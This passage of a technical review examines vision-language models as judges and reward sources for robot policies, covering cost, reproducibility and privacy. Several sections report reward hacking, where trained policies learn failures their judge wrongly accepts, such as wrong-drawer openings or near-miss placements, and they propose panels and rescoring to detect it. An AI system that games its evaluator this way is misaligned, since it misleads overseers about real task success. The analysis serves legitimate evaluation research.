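| Judge | GPT-5, success or failure | GPT-4o, score from 0 to 5 |
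| Correlation of scores (Pearson) | 0.85 | 0.989 |
| Correlation of ranks (Spearman) | 0.75 | 0.970 |

RoboWorld's agreement is impressive, especially since its policies had to react to generated images. Much of its advantage over OSCAR may come from the rubric and the larger number of rollouts. RoboWorld's Pearson correlation drops to 0.901, not far above OSCAR's, when GPT-4o's success rates replace the rubric scores. The result doesn't depend on GPT-4o alone, since Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a correlation of 0.944 with the same rubric.

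OSCAR's success rates differed from the real ones by only 1.73 percentage points on average, which is surprisingly little given that its judge, GPT-5, misses a third of real successes. With GPT-5's measured error rates, accurate videos would produce a difference that small only if the policies' real success rates were about 19% to 27%. If the real rates are outside that range, the world model's errors are probably offsetting the judge's, and switching to even a better judge could make the reported rates less accurate.

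Both systems were tested on one type of robot arm, with starting images from real RoboArena sessions. Jeon and colleagues also edited some of these images to place the robot in settings such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and an operating room. With 746 edited images as starting points, RoboWorld's scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard, so the policies kept roughly the same order when the background changed. Nobody has tried the policies in a real mine, so this result can't establish how they would perform there.

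### A fine-tuned judge and human scorers

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, had people rate from 0 to 3 whether a generated rollout reached the same outcome as the real one. A rollout with the right outcome scored 3 if the video was convincing and 2 if it had visible faults. A rollout with the wrong outcome scored 1 if the video was stable and 0 if it was incoherent. The rollouts came from world models entered in a competition by more than 100 teams, and three people scored each rollout.

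The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to reproduce these ratings. On more than 5,000 videos, it gave the same score as people 87.8% of the time and came within one point 99.2% of the time. Its weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large errors more, was 0.73. A one-point error can still be serious, because the difference between 2 and 1 is whether the outcome was right.

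This judge is a specialist, so its accuracy is not evidence for using an unmodified model. GigaWorld-1 also tested an unmodified model, Qwen3-VL, with only a prompt. Its scores for how well a video followed the instruction correlated at 0.84 with human ratings of the competing world models. Its scores for the realism of contact between robot and object correlated at −0.11, so they were useless for choosing a world model. Judges of real recordings also struggle with contact, and in generated video, contact is where objects most often deform or disappear.

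Longer rollouts are even harder. Ma and colleagues found that several general video generators produced plausible footage at first but did not keep the viewpoint and objects consistent over 40 seconds. A judge's error rate on short generated clips may therefore understate its error rate on long tasks.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google (2025) ran the company's robot policies in a world model based on its video generator Veo, and a person scored the success of every generated rollout. Wan and colleagues describe the evaluation as covering ordinary conditions, unfamiliar ones and red-teaming, which is a deliberate search for failures.

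Human scoring takes more labour, but it still saves robot time and makes the source of an error easier to find. Comparing human labels with the VLM's labels on a sample of generated rollouts gives the VLM's error rates on generated video. To estimate the world model's errors, a laboratory can run the same policies from the same starting scenes on a real robot and compare the outcomes with the human labels. If it compares only the VLM's success rates with the real ones, it can't tell whether the VLM or the world model needs improvement.

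## When a policy is trained or selected on the judge's score

In the evaluations described so far, the policies were finished before any judge scored them, so the judge's mistakes could distort the results but couldn't change how the robot behaved. When a policy is trained on the judge's score, it can learn behavior that the judge mistakenly scores highly.

Wan and colleagues distinguish uses of a score by whether the behaviour being judged was optimised to score well. When a laboratory ranks finished policies or picks good recordings from a fixed collection, it was not, and the judge's random mistakes largely average out. When the score serves as a reward, training searches for behaviour that scores highly, so a single rare kind of failure that the judge wrongly accepts can make the score useless.

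Selecting a policy on the judge's score is less risky than training on it, because the laboratory can only choose among policies that already exist. Still, the highest-scoring of 50 policies is likely to be one that the judge overrates. If the chosen policy then collects the training data for the next one, repeated selection becomes a form of training on the judge's score.

### How training undermines an accurate judge

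Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts to put a cup in the sink. It succeeds in 20, leaves the cup on the rim in 5, and fails obviously in 75. The judge accepts 90% of the successes, 80% of the cups on the rim and 2% of the obvious failures. The laboratory retrains the policy on the accepted attempts, and the new policy reproduces their mix of outcomes. These invented figures show two rounds:

| | Success | Cup on the rim | Obvious failure | Judge's specificity |
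|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 20% | 5% | 75% | 93% |
| After one round | 77% | 17% | 6% | 41% |
| After two rounds | 83% | 16% | under 1% | 21% |

The judge scores each kind of attempt exactly as it did at the start. Its specificity falls sharply because training removes the failures the judge detects, leaving those it misses. The policy has improved a great deal, but it now leaves the cup on the rim about three times as often as before.

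Training can also fail completely. Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated robot to put a nut on a peg, using only an unmodified VLM's verdicts as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. On their demonstrations of this task, Qwen3-VL-8B had been more likely to accept an unfinished state than a finished one, so finishing would not have earned a robot more reward.

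### When success and failure rise together

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured what policies learn from two specialist judges, Robometer and RoboReward 8B. It used reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. The main task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The original policy did this in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%.

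| Reward used in training | Change in success, in points | Change in wrong-drawer failures, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A laboratory that tracked only the success rate would have been satisfied with all three, and probably with Robometer's accuracy too. Robometer ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The overall figure was high because the other failures were far more numerous and easy to recognise.

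To explain the result, Luo and colleagues use a standard formula for training that maximises reward but penalises departures from the original policy:

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

When β is large, the penalty is strong and training is mild, and an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all the attempts it can replace. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Both outcomes were well above the overall average, so wrong-drawer failures became more common along with successes. With stronger training, the highest scores matter most, and the success rate falls if those scores belong to failures.

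The rule can predict trouble before training starts. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube next to a decoy, and the original policy chose between the cubes by position. Stacking the wrong cube therefore replaced stacking the right one, so the relevant comparison was between those two outcomes. The rule predicted that Robometer would encourage wrong stacks in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. The rule was right in all nine studies, and seven of those predictions were made in advance.

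The check takes 120 to 512 attempts by the original policy, while one training run takes 5,040. A person can label the videos of the attempts used in the check, so a laboratory could run the same check on a general VLM before using it as a reward.

The problem also carried over to a physical robot arm. Training policies in simulation on Robometer's scores raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of physical trials, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on true completion. Luo and colleagues found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, they return every object the instruction doesn't name to its original place, render the images again and have Robometer score the new images, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of physical trials, but the method requires training in a simulator.

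### A judge inside the loop and one outside it

*Keep or Roll Back?*, from November 2026, studies policies that repeatedly retrain on their own attempts. In its three simulated manipulation tasks, a robot arm puts a grocery item in a basket. The starting policies succeed 49% to 75% of the time.

In each generation, the policy makes 300 attempts and a classifier labels them from the final camera images. The policy trains further on the attempts labelled as successes, and the classifier retrains on its own labels. A statistical test then compares the new policy with the old one from matched starting conditions. The loop keeps the new policy if the test finds a clear gain and otherwise returns to the old one.

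Different versions of the loop used different judges to supply the verdicts for that test. In one, the classifier itself was the judge. In another, a "sealed" judge outside the loop applied the simulator's success rule to starting conditions hidden from the training process. This version of the test could use up to 1,000 pairs of attempts and was designed to limit the chance of accepting a worse policy to 5%. In a third, the simulator's rule scored the loop's own 300 pairs. In three further runs, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B replaced the classifier, both choosing the training attempts and deciding what to keep.

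| Judge that decided | New policies tested | Kept | Kept although worse | Confirmed gains rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed judge | 45 | 12 | – | – |
| Classifier | 45 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| True outcomes on the loop's own pairs | 45 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 15 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The sealed judge's findings define the last two columns. Despite the classifier's mistakes, its final policies gained an average of 21 percentage points over the starting policies, compared with 18 under the sealed judge. From new starting positions, the gains shrank to 2 and 6 points, respectively.

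The classifier failed in two ways. First, it accepted what the paper describes as failures that look like successes. One policy learned to finish with the gripper holding the can at the near edge of the basket, which differs from success by a few pixels. The classifier accepted 65 of that policy's 196 failures. A copy of the classifier from before the loop also accepted the examples the researchers checked, so the policy had exploited an existing weakness.

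The second problem, a failure-free refresh, occurred when the classifier was retrained on a generation of attempts that included no failures. The retrained classifier then accepted failures that its earlier version would have rejected. This happened in three generations of one run, and in one of them the classifier accepted all 36 of the next policy's failures.

To find out whether models trained outside the loop would have done better, the researchers had four general VLMs and RoboReward 8B score the recorded attempts:

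| Judge | Look-alike failures accepted (of 196) | Failures accepted after the failure-free refresh (of 36) | Decisions matching those from true outcomes (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 33% | 100% | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 69% | 0% | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23% | 0% | 24 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34% | 0% | 27 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3% | 0% | 26 |
| RoboReward 8B | 42% | 0% | 24 |

All five models avoided the second problem because the loop did not retrain them. Only two did better than the classifier on the look-alikes. Qwen3-VL-32B did much better, but it missed 31% of real successes, and its decisions were less accurate than the classifier's. The researchers did not test any commercial models. They used labelled attempts from each task to set the models' thresholds, so this was not a zero-shot test.

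The loop was similarly conservative in the three runs that used Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge. It never kept a worse policy, even though one candidate succeeded 80 percentage points less often than its predecessor. The test needed 120 pairs to reject that candidate using the model's verdicts and 11 using true outcomes. The loop also rolled back two confirmed gains. One would have been rolled back on the same 300 pairs even with perfect verdicts, and the other was rolled back because of errors in the model's verdicts.

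A more accurate judge can't solve every problem of this kind. The paper splits the gap between the gain a loop reports and the gain a sealed judge finds into two parts:

reported gain − sealed gain = (reported gain − true gain on the loop's data) + (true gain on the loop's data − sealed gain)

The first part is the judge's error. The second is the share of a real improvement that doesn't carry over to new conditions, which a judge given only the loop's data can't detect. In a simulated driving experiment, policies improved by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 on the loop's own scenes, but lost 0.08 to 0.11 in an unfamiliar city. An error-free judge of the loop's own scenes would have kept 8 of the 15 policies, while the sealed test kept none. On a wider set of driving policies with known differences, the sealed test accepted 11 of 12 real gains and none of 59 losses, so strictness alone doesn't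 explain why it rejected all 15.

### Robots trained on a model's reward

Lee and colleagues first used simulation to test whether more accurate rewards produce better policies. They measured the error of a VLM, before fine-tuning and at several stages during it, on recordings it had not trained on. They then used each version to provide the reward for training policies on three tasks. Accuracy and final policy performance had a correlation of 0.83. This is good evidence that accuracy matters, but all the versions came from one model family and were tested on the same three tasks. The correlation could be different among unrelated judges if they make different kinds of mistakes.

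They then trained a physical robot arm on two tasks, with one reward at the end of each attempt. The success rates come from 20 trials each:

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Pull a drawer open |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Training on the specialist RoboReward's scores clearly worked better than training on Gemini's, in line with RoboReward's smaller error on RoboRewardBench. With so few trials, the difference between RoboReward and the human on the monkey task (10 successes against 15) could be chance, but the difference between RoboReward and Gemini (10 against 2) is much harder to explain by chance.

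Memmel and colleagues got a much better result from a general model, Gemini 3 Flash, using D&A, a method that has a VLM describe the video before scoring it. The instruction was "put the fruit in the bowl", but the original policy kept picking up an ice cream cone instead of the banana and succeeded only 10% of the time. D&A gave the ice cream attempts zero reward, and after about 90 minutes of training the robot succeeded every time. TOPReward gave high rewards for both objects, and the policy trained on its rewards succeeded 5% of the time. TOPReward ran on a smaller Qwen model, though, so the method may not account for the whole difference.

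Memmel and colleagues also used D&A on existing recordings. For one task, they had 50 good, 50 clumsy and 50 failed demonstrations of moving a book into a box. A policy that imitated the good and clumsy ones succeeded 20% of the time, and using D&A's scores to favour useful movements raised that to 100%. For another book task, they kept only the 35% of movements that most increased the progress score, and the resulting policy took 19 seconds on its successful attempts instead of 29. Both experiments are selection in Wan and colleagues' sense, because the recordings were fixed before D&A scored them. Only the fruit experiment gave a policy the chance to exploit D&A's mistakes.

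The third approach limits when the model has to judge. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.5, with its weights unchanged, to check for success. At the start of each attempt, a video generator takes the robot's starting image and produces a clip of the task going well. During the attempt, a small network compares the camera images with the end of that clip. If none is similar enough, the attempt earns no success reward and is not sent to GPT-5.5. Otherwise, GPT-5.5 receives the starting image, the most similar camera image and the clip's last frame, and outputs 1 or 0.

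On a tap-closing task, GPT-5.5 judged all the test images correctly when given the reference images, but only 42% without them. Its accuracy also depended on which camera image it judged. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes when the arm was close to its position in the reference, but recognised 20% of successes and 80% of failures when the arm was far from that position, a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

The policies in this study were trained from scratch, so they also received a smaller reward for resembling the generated clip. With that reward alone, some policies learned to imitate the arm's movements without completing the task. The full method produced better policies than five trained reward models on 12 simulated tasks. It also worked on three tasks with a physical arm, although a person could step in to guide the robot during training. Liu and colleagues use a frozen judge, but their system is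 not zero-shot, because each task needs three to five expert videos to train the video generator and the comparison network.

### Why some judges worked as rewards

The successful judges gave no reward for the failures their policies were most likely to drift towards. D&A rejected the ice cream cone, and GPT-5.5 rejected attempts that copied the movement without achieving the result. Robometer rewarded attempts that used the wrong drawer, and TOPReward made nearly the same mistake with the wrong object. D&A's prompt forbids substituting another object for the one in the instruction.

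Both successful methods also gave the model a definition of the finished state. D&A described it in words, and Liu and colleagues used an image. The nut-on-peg judge had only the instruction.

The training method is a less convincing explanation. Lee et al. and Memmel et al. steered an existing policy without changing its weights, which limits how far its behaviour can drift. But Luo et al. restricted some of their policies in a similar way, and wrong-object failures still increased in 11 of 20 runs. Liu et al. succeeded without an existing policy. These studies differ in model, prompt, task and training method, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributed.

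A success rate also doesn't show what happens in the unsuccessful attempts. This doesn't matter for D&A's task, where the success rate was 100%, but at RoboReward's 50%, one type of failure could have become more common. That happened in Luo and colleagues' drawer task, where, with the same model, the rate of wrong-drawer failures nearly doubled while the success rate rose.

### Rescoring with judges the policy never trained against

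Wan and colleagues propose a direct test for a policy that has learned to satisfy its judge. The laboratory takes the first and last saved versions of the policy and scores their rollouts twice, once with the judge used in training and once with a panel of judges that played no part in it. The share of the gain that the panel confirms is

confirmed share = panel's gain / training judge's gain

In this invented example, each version makes 100 attempts and the panel decides by majority:

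| | Accepted, first version | Accepted, last version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| Panel | 32 | 47 | 15 |

The confirmed share is 15 / 50, or 30%. A share near 100% would mean that the panel measured almost the same gain as the training judge, and a negative share would mean that it measured a decline. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting both gains alongside the share, because the ratio becomes unstable when the training judge's gain is small. With 100 attempts per version, the 95% range for the panel's gain is about 2 to 28 points.

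They also suggest tracking, at every saved version, the share of the training judge's accepted attempts that the panel rejects. If the panel rejects 4 of the first 30 and 35 of the last 80, that share has risen from 13% to 44%. This would reveal the problem while the laboratory can still stop training.

The confirmed share can understate or overstate how much of the gain is real. If a perfect training judge measured an entirely real improvement, a panel with the error rates of OSCAR's GPT-5 judge would confirm only 56% of it. Overstating the real share is more dangerous. Robometer and RoboReward 8B both gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer, so a panel consisting only of one would have confirmed much of the false gain of a policy trained on the other's scores. A panel therefore needs judges with different weaknesses, and a sample of human labels to check that their weaknesses differ.

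In September 2026, Wan and colleagues found no shared robot benchmark that measures how easily a policy can exploit each judge. *Keep or Roll Back?* surveyed 56 self-improvement loops and found none that had tracked and counted such exploitation across generations. *CriticHack*, published in October, comes closest so far. It trains policies against several judges under the same conditions and compares the results with true outcomes. But it covers two simulated tasks, with physical trials for one, and doesn't test any general VLM as a reward.

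## Cost, version changes and other effects of relying on a third-party API

Using panels of judges, repeating verdicts and swapping the order of images all multiply the number of requests a laboratory sends. If the judge is Gemini or GPT, the laboratory pays for each request. It also depends on another company to keep the same model available and to handle the recordings properly.

### The price of 10,000 verdicts

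The cost formula from ElMallah and colleagues has one charge for text and another for each image. Google's current prices fit a slightly different formula, because Google converts images into tokens and charges for them at the same rate as text. The original formula also leaves out the model's answer, which costs five times as much per token as the input. With both changes, it becomes

cost per rollout = a × (T + k × M) + b × R

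Here a and b are the prices of an input token and an output token, T is the number of text tokens in the prompt, M is the number of images, k is the number of tokens per image, and R is the number of output tokens, including reasoning tokens.

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 rollouts and sends 32 frames of each. If each image takes 300 tokens and the text takes 400, each rollout uses 10,000 input tokens, plus an assumed 500 tokens of output. The number of tokens per image depends on the model and the resolution, so a laboratory should check it on a few of its own recordings first.

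In December 2026, Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens. Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's most expensive models, costs $4 and $20. The whole job therefore costs about $94 with Flash and $500 with Argon. Changing one assumption at a time gives these totals:

| Request | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
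|---|---|---|
| As described | $94 | $500 |
| Sent as a batch at half price | $47 | $250 |
| Three cameras, 32 frames from each | $238 | $1,268 |
| 1,200 tokens per image | $310 | $1,652 |
| 5,000 output tokens, mostly reasoning | $263 | $1,400 |
| Every rollout judged three times | $281 | $1,500 |

The half-price batch rate comes from Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing*, which also confirms that Google bills for reasoning tokens. The $500 for Argon happens to match the example price in StepEval's sample report.

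These totals will soon be out of date. Argon cost half as much until November 30, and the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on January 1, 2027. *Google Gemini*, ChangeRadar's price tracker, listed Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge in FailBench, at $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens in August. At those rates the job would cost $65.

A person who takes 30 seconds to label a rollout and earns $20 an hour would need 83 hours to label all 10,000, at a cost of about $1,670. That is 18 times the basic Flash price but only slightly more than the price of Argon with long reasoning. A laboratory that pays several people to label each rollout would save more by using a model.

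Both sums are small compared with the cost of running the trials on a physical robot. At the pace of the OpenVLA evaluation, 10,000 rollouts would take around 400 hours of human labour. The choice of judge affects the budget much more when the recordings already exist or come from a world model.

Methods that query the judge repeatedly can also be expensive. Gumbsch and colleagues' instruction search needs roughly 300,000 answers for one task. With five frames per request and no reasoning, these would cost about $430 with Flash and $2,280 with Argon.

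### What the extra requests achieve

The two-point gain from FailBench's three-model vote would mean about 200 more correct verdicts in 10,000 rollouts split evenly between successes and failures. If all three models cost as much as Flash, the two additional models would add $188 to the bill.

A person could check 1,000 randomly chosen rollouts for about $167. Since the single judge is wrong about 24% of the time, that person would correct about 240 verdicts if they made no mistakes. The laboratory would also learn the judge's error rates on its own robot, which it can't learn from the vote.

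The cropping method of Navasardyan and colleagues was also more cost-effective than voting. It gained 2.4 points, and its four extra frames add only about an eighth more images to a 32-frame request.

RoboWorld saves money without changing any scores by not judging the second half of a rollout when the first half is judged a success. If the judge accepts 40% of first halves, this saves 20% of the requests. Jeon and colleagues also tile the three camera views into a single image. This avoids paying for three images at each moment, but each view fills at most a quarter of the image, which could hide small details.

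### Waiting for the answer

In October 2026, ModelIndex's *Gemini 4 Argon API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed a 2.2-second delay before Argon's first token and a speed of 105 tokens per second after that. A 500-token answer would take about 7 seconds, and a 5,000-token answer about 50 seconds. A request with many images could take longer.

Response time hardly matters for recordings that already exist, because a laboratory can send many requests at once. Judging 10,000 rollouts one after another would take 19 hours with the shorter answers, but about an hour with 20 requests in parallel.

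The delay matters more when a robot has to wait for the evaluator's result. An AutoEval station completes a rollout about every 100 seconds, so a 7-second wait would add about 7% to the time per rollout and a 50-second wait would add 50%, unless the robot resets the scene in the meantime. Even 7 seconds would be too long for a policy that needs a reward after every movement.

A robot that learns from an API's verdicts also stops learning when the API fails. Two days after Argon's release, ModelIndex listed its availability as 99.4% through Google's cloud platform but 82.6% through Google AI Studio. Google Cloud generally doesn't charge for failed requests, but the laboratory still has to detect and resend them.

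### Identical requests, different verdicts

Researchers often set a model's temperature to 0 to make its answers repeatable. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and at 0 the model should always choose the most probable one. But small numerical differences between runs on the provider's servers can change which token is most probable.

When Zhao and Yang repeated their requests, 5% to 7% of verdicts changed, including verdicts from Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7 Flash, which both ran at temperature 0. The repeated requests used clips that the judges had already classified correctly, so verdicts on less clear clips would probably change more often.

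If 6% of verdicts change at random, with changes in either direction equally likely, the success rate from 100 rollouts will typically move by two or three percentage points when the laboratory repeats the scoring. With 10,000 rollouts, it will move by only about a quarter of a point, but around 600 verdicts will still have changed. That matters if the laboratory uses the verdicts to choose recordings for a training set.

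Variation can be much larger on harder questions. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges of written answers that help blind and low-vision users understand videos. The judges had to identify which of 12 kinds of mistake each answer contained. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict in all three runs for 66% of the answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 90%. Kimi-VL-A3B, a small open model, was consistent on 85% but identified the mistake correctly in only 15% of cases, so repeating a judge's runs is a poor substitute for checking its verdicts against known outcomes.

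Changing a model's settings can affect its results more than repeating the test does. FailBench's main test used the settings recommended for each model, and on the RoboArena recordings Gemma 4 31B had a balanced accuracy of 0.70 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.72. When Navasardyan and colleagues made the settings as deterministic as possible, Gemma reached 0.80 and Gemini 0.74. A laboratory choosing between the two for similar recordings could pick either, depending on which run it looked at.

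### When the provider changes or retires the model

A new model version can cause a larger problem because it may be biased in a different direction, and averaging doesn't remove bias. If a policy succeeds in 40% of its attempts, the reported rate would be 32% with the error rates measured for OSCAR's GPT-5 judge and 56% with those estimated for Gemini 3 Flash on FailBench. Someone who switched from the first judge to the second between experiments could report a 24-point improvement in a policy that had not changed. These error rates come from different companies' models and different recordings, so an update to a single model may well have a smaller effect.

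A ranking of policies is more likely than their success rates to stay the same when the judge model changes. When Jeon and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between RoboWorld's success rates and RoboArena's scores fell only from 0.901 to 0.876. But a correlation doesn't show whether the two judges report the same success rates, so a laboratory can't safely combine old scores from one with new scores from the other.

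Once a provider retires a model, nobody can repeat the measurements made with it. GPT-4V was the judge in several early experiments, but in December 2024 OpenAI shut down the preview models that gave API customers access to it, so researchers can no longer test how it would score a new policy. Studies that depend on GPT-4o, including WorldGym and RoboWorld, have the same weakness.

The best protection is to keep the recordings. At most of the prices above, rescoring 10,000 old rollouts with a new judge costs a few hundred dollars, while repeating them on a robot could take hundreds of hours. If the old judge is still available, the laboratory should also run both judges on the same human-labelled sample to see how much of a change in the success rate comes from the new judge.

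### What a paper should record

Zhao and Yang's study is a good example of how to document a judge. They published the prompts, the selected clips, the code and every raw answer, which lets readers recalculate all the results without access to the models. They also gave the date of the requests, October 1, 2026, and named OpenRouter, the service through which they reached the three models. A paper that relies on a model's verdicts should include:

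- the exact model version, the provider and the dates of the requests
- the full prompt, with the order of any images and text
- the cameras, the number of frames, how the researchers chose them and the image resolution
- the temperature, the reasoning effort and the limit on output length
- the rule for turning answers into scores, and the number of unusable answers
- the raw answers, together with the recordings and any human labels

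Studies should report the number of unusable answers separately so that readers can judge whether leaving them out matters. Leaving them out can bias the result if they are more common for difficult recordings. In Zhao and Yang's main run, their software could not read 5 of Qwen's 1,440 answers, which is too few to matter much.

The judge's saved raw answers preserve the evidence for a published result even after the provider withdraws the model, but scoring a new policy by the same standard requires running the judge.

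### What the provider withholds and receives

A closed API withholds the model's weights and often its token probabilities, which rules out methods such as TOPReward. It may also hide the model's reasoning, which makes the causes of its mistakes harder to find.

Evaluating recordings through a third-party API sends them to the provider. A video of a household robot may show residents' faces, documents on a table or the layout of their home, and one from a factory may show an unreleased product. Google uses content from the free tier of the Gemini API to improve its products, but not content from the paid tier. A student who tests Gemini as a judge on the free tier may therefore be giving Google footage that the people in it agreed to share only for research.

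The paid tier's promise covers product improvement, so a laboratory also needs to check the terms on how long Google stores a video and who may view it. Sending requests through an intermediary such as OpenRouter adds another company whose terms apply. Some laboratories must also keep data in a particular region, and Google Cloud charges 10% more for Argon when customers don't use its global service.

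The free tier is also a risk for benchmarks. For example, sending OpenGVL's two hidden datasets to a judge through a free tier would undermine the purpose of hiding them.

A laboratory can share less by cropping or blacking out most of each image before sending it. Neither change made Gemma less accurate overall in FailBench, but Google's Gemini chose the regions, so it had already received frames showing the full scene. To avoid this, a laboratory would need to choose the regions with a model on its own computers. Gemma can do this, but cropping to the regions it chose raised its accuracy by less than one point.

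Contracts may also limit how a laboratory uses the verdicts. Providers' terms have commonly prohibited customers from using a model's output to develop competing models. A specialist judge trained on GPT's verdicts could plausibly fall under such a rule. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a policy that only moves a robot arm, although such a policy might compete with Google's own robot policies. A laboratory that plans to train on the verdicts should check the current terms before collecting them.

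### When the judge and the policy come from the same company

Google sells access to models that can be used as judges, and it also builds robot policies. If Gemini is used to compare one of Google's policies with a rival's, readers may reasonably ask whether the result is biased towards Google's.

No published study appears to have measured how much model judges favor their own output in robot evaluation. The closest evidence comes from *VIABLE*, in which Zhao and colleagues had each judge compare its own written answer with a reference answer, presenting every pair in both orders. GPT-5.4 chose its own answer both times in 94% of pairs, Qwen3-VL-8B in 88% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 73%.

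Length doesn't seem to explain why GPT-5.4 preferred its own answers to the references, because in a separate test it consistently chose a needlessly longer answer in only 3% of pairs. But its answers may have been better. To rule that out, researchers would need to know how often people or unrelated judges also preferred GPT-5.4's answers.

The result may not carry over to robots, because a rollout contains no text written by the judge and so no familiar writing style for it to recognise. A more plausible danger is that the policy and the judge share a weakness. If both are built on the same vision model and that model confuses two objects, the robot will pick up the wrong one and the judge will accept it.

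FailBench provides a rough test of whether models from one company make the same mistakes. Gemini and Gemma, both from Google, shared 27% of their combined errors. Gemini and GPT-4o shared 26%, and the average for all pairs of judges was 28%. Gemini and Gemma therefore don't seem to share unusually many errors, but this comparison involves two judges, and a policy built on Gemini might still have more in common with a Gemini judge.

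Researchers could test for favouritism directly by collecting failed rollouts from policies built on two companies' models, A and B, and showing all of them to a judge from each company. The measure would be

favouritism = (A's judge − B's judge on A's failures) − (A's judge − B's judge on B's failures)

where each term is the share of those failures that the judge accepts. Subtracting the second difference removes the effect of one judge simply being more lenient. A positive result would mean that the judges are relatively more lenient towards policies from their own companies. Until someone runs such a test, a comparison between companies' policies should use human labels, or at least a judge from a company that built none of them.

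### Open-weight judges

The laboratory can avoid many of these problems by running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. It can keep a copy, so nobody else can update or retire its judge. The recordings stay on its own computers, and the laboratory can read the token probabilities.

The loss of accuracy may be small, since Gemma 4 31B nearly matched Gemini 3 Flash on FailBench. But Gemini 3 Flash is no longer among Google's best models, so the gap between Gemma and the best current judges could be larger.

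The main cost is hardware. At the usual 16 bits per weight, 31 billion weights take up 62 gigabytes, plus memory for the images. That requires a large data-centre GPU or several smaller ones. Compressing the weights to 4 bits reduces them to about 16 gigabytes, but the compressed model may make different mistakes, so the laboratory has to measure its error rates again.

The running cost is modest for a laboratory that has or can rent such a GPU. Zhao and colleagues estimate that *VIABLE*'s roughly 312,000 judgments, made with smaller open models, took about 167 GPU hours per model, or 1,900 judgments an hour. If Gemma took five times as long per judgment, 10,000 rollouts would need about 27 hours, which would cost $80 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Gemini 3.8 Flash would cost about the same, at $94. Price is therefore a weak reason to choose an open model for a job of this size,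 and keeping control of the judge is a much better one.

Companies also host open models and charge by the token. The laboratory then does not need its own GPU, but it again faces the questions about sending data to a third party, and the company may run a compressed version of the model. Still, if the company shuts down, the laboratory can run the same weights elsewhere.

To keep the judge's verdicts consistent, the laboratory has to save the prompt, the settings and the software that prepares the images as well as the weights. Gemma's result on the RoboArena recordings changed by ten points with the same published model. After every change to the computer or software, the laboratory can rescore a few labelled recordings and check whether the verdicts still match.
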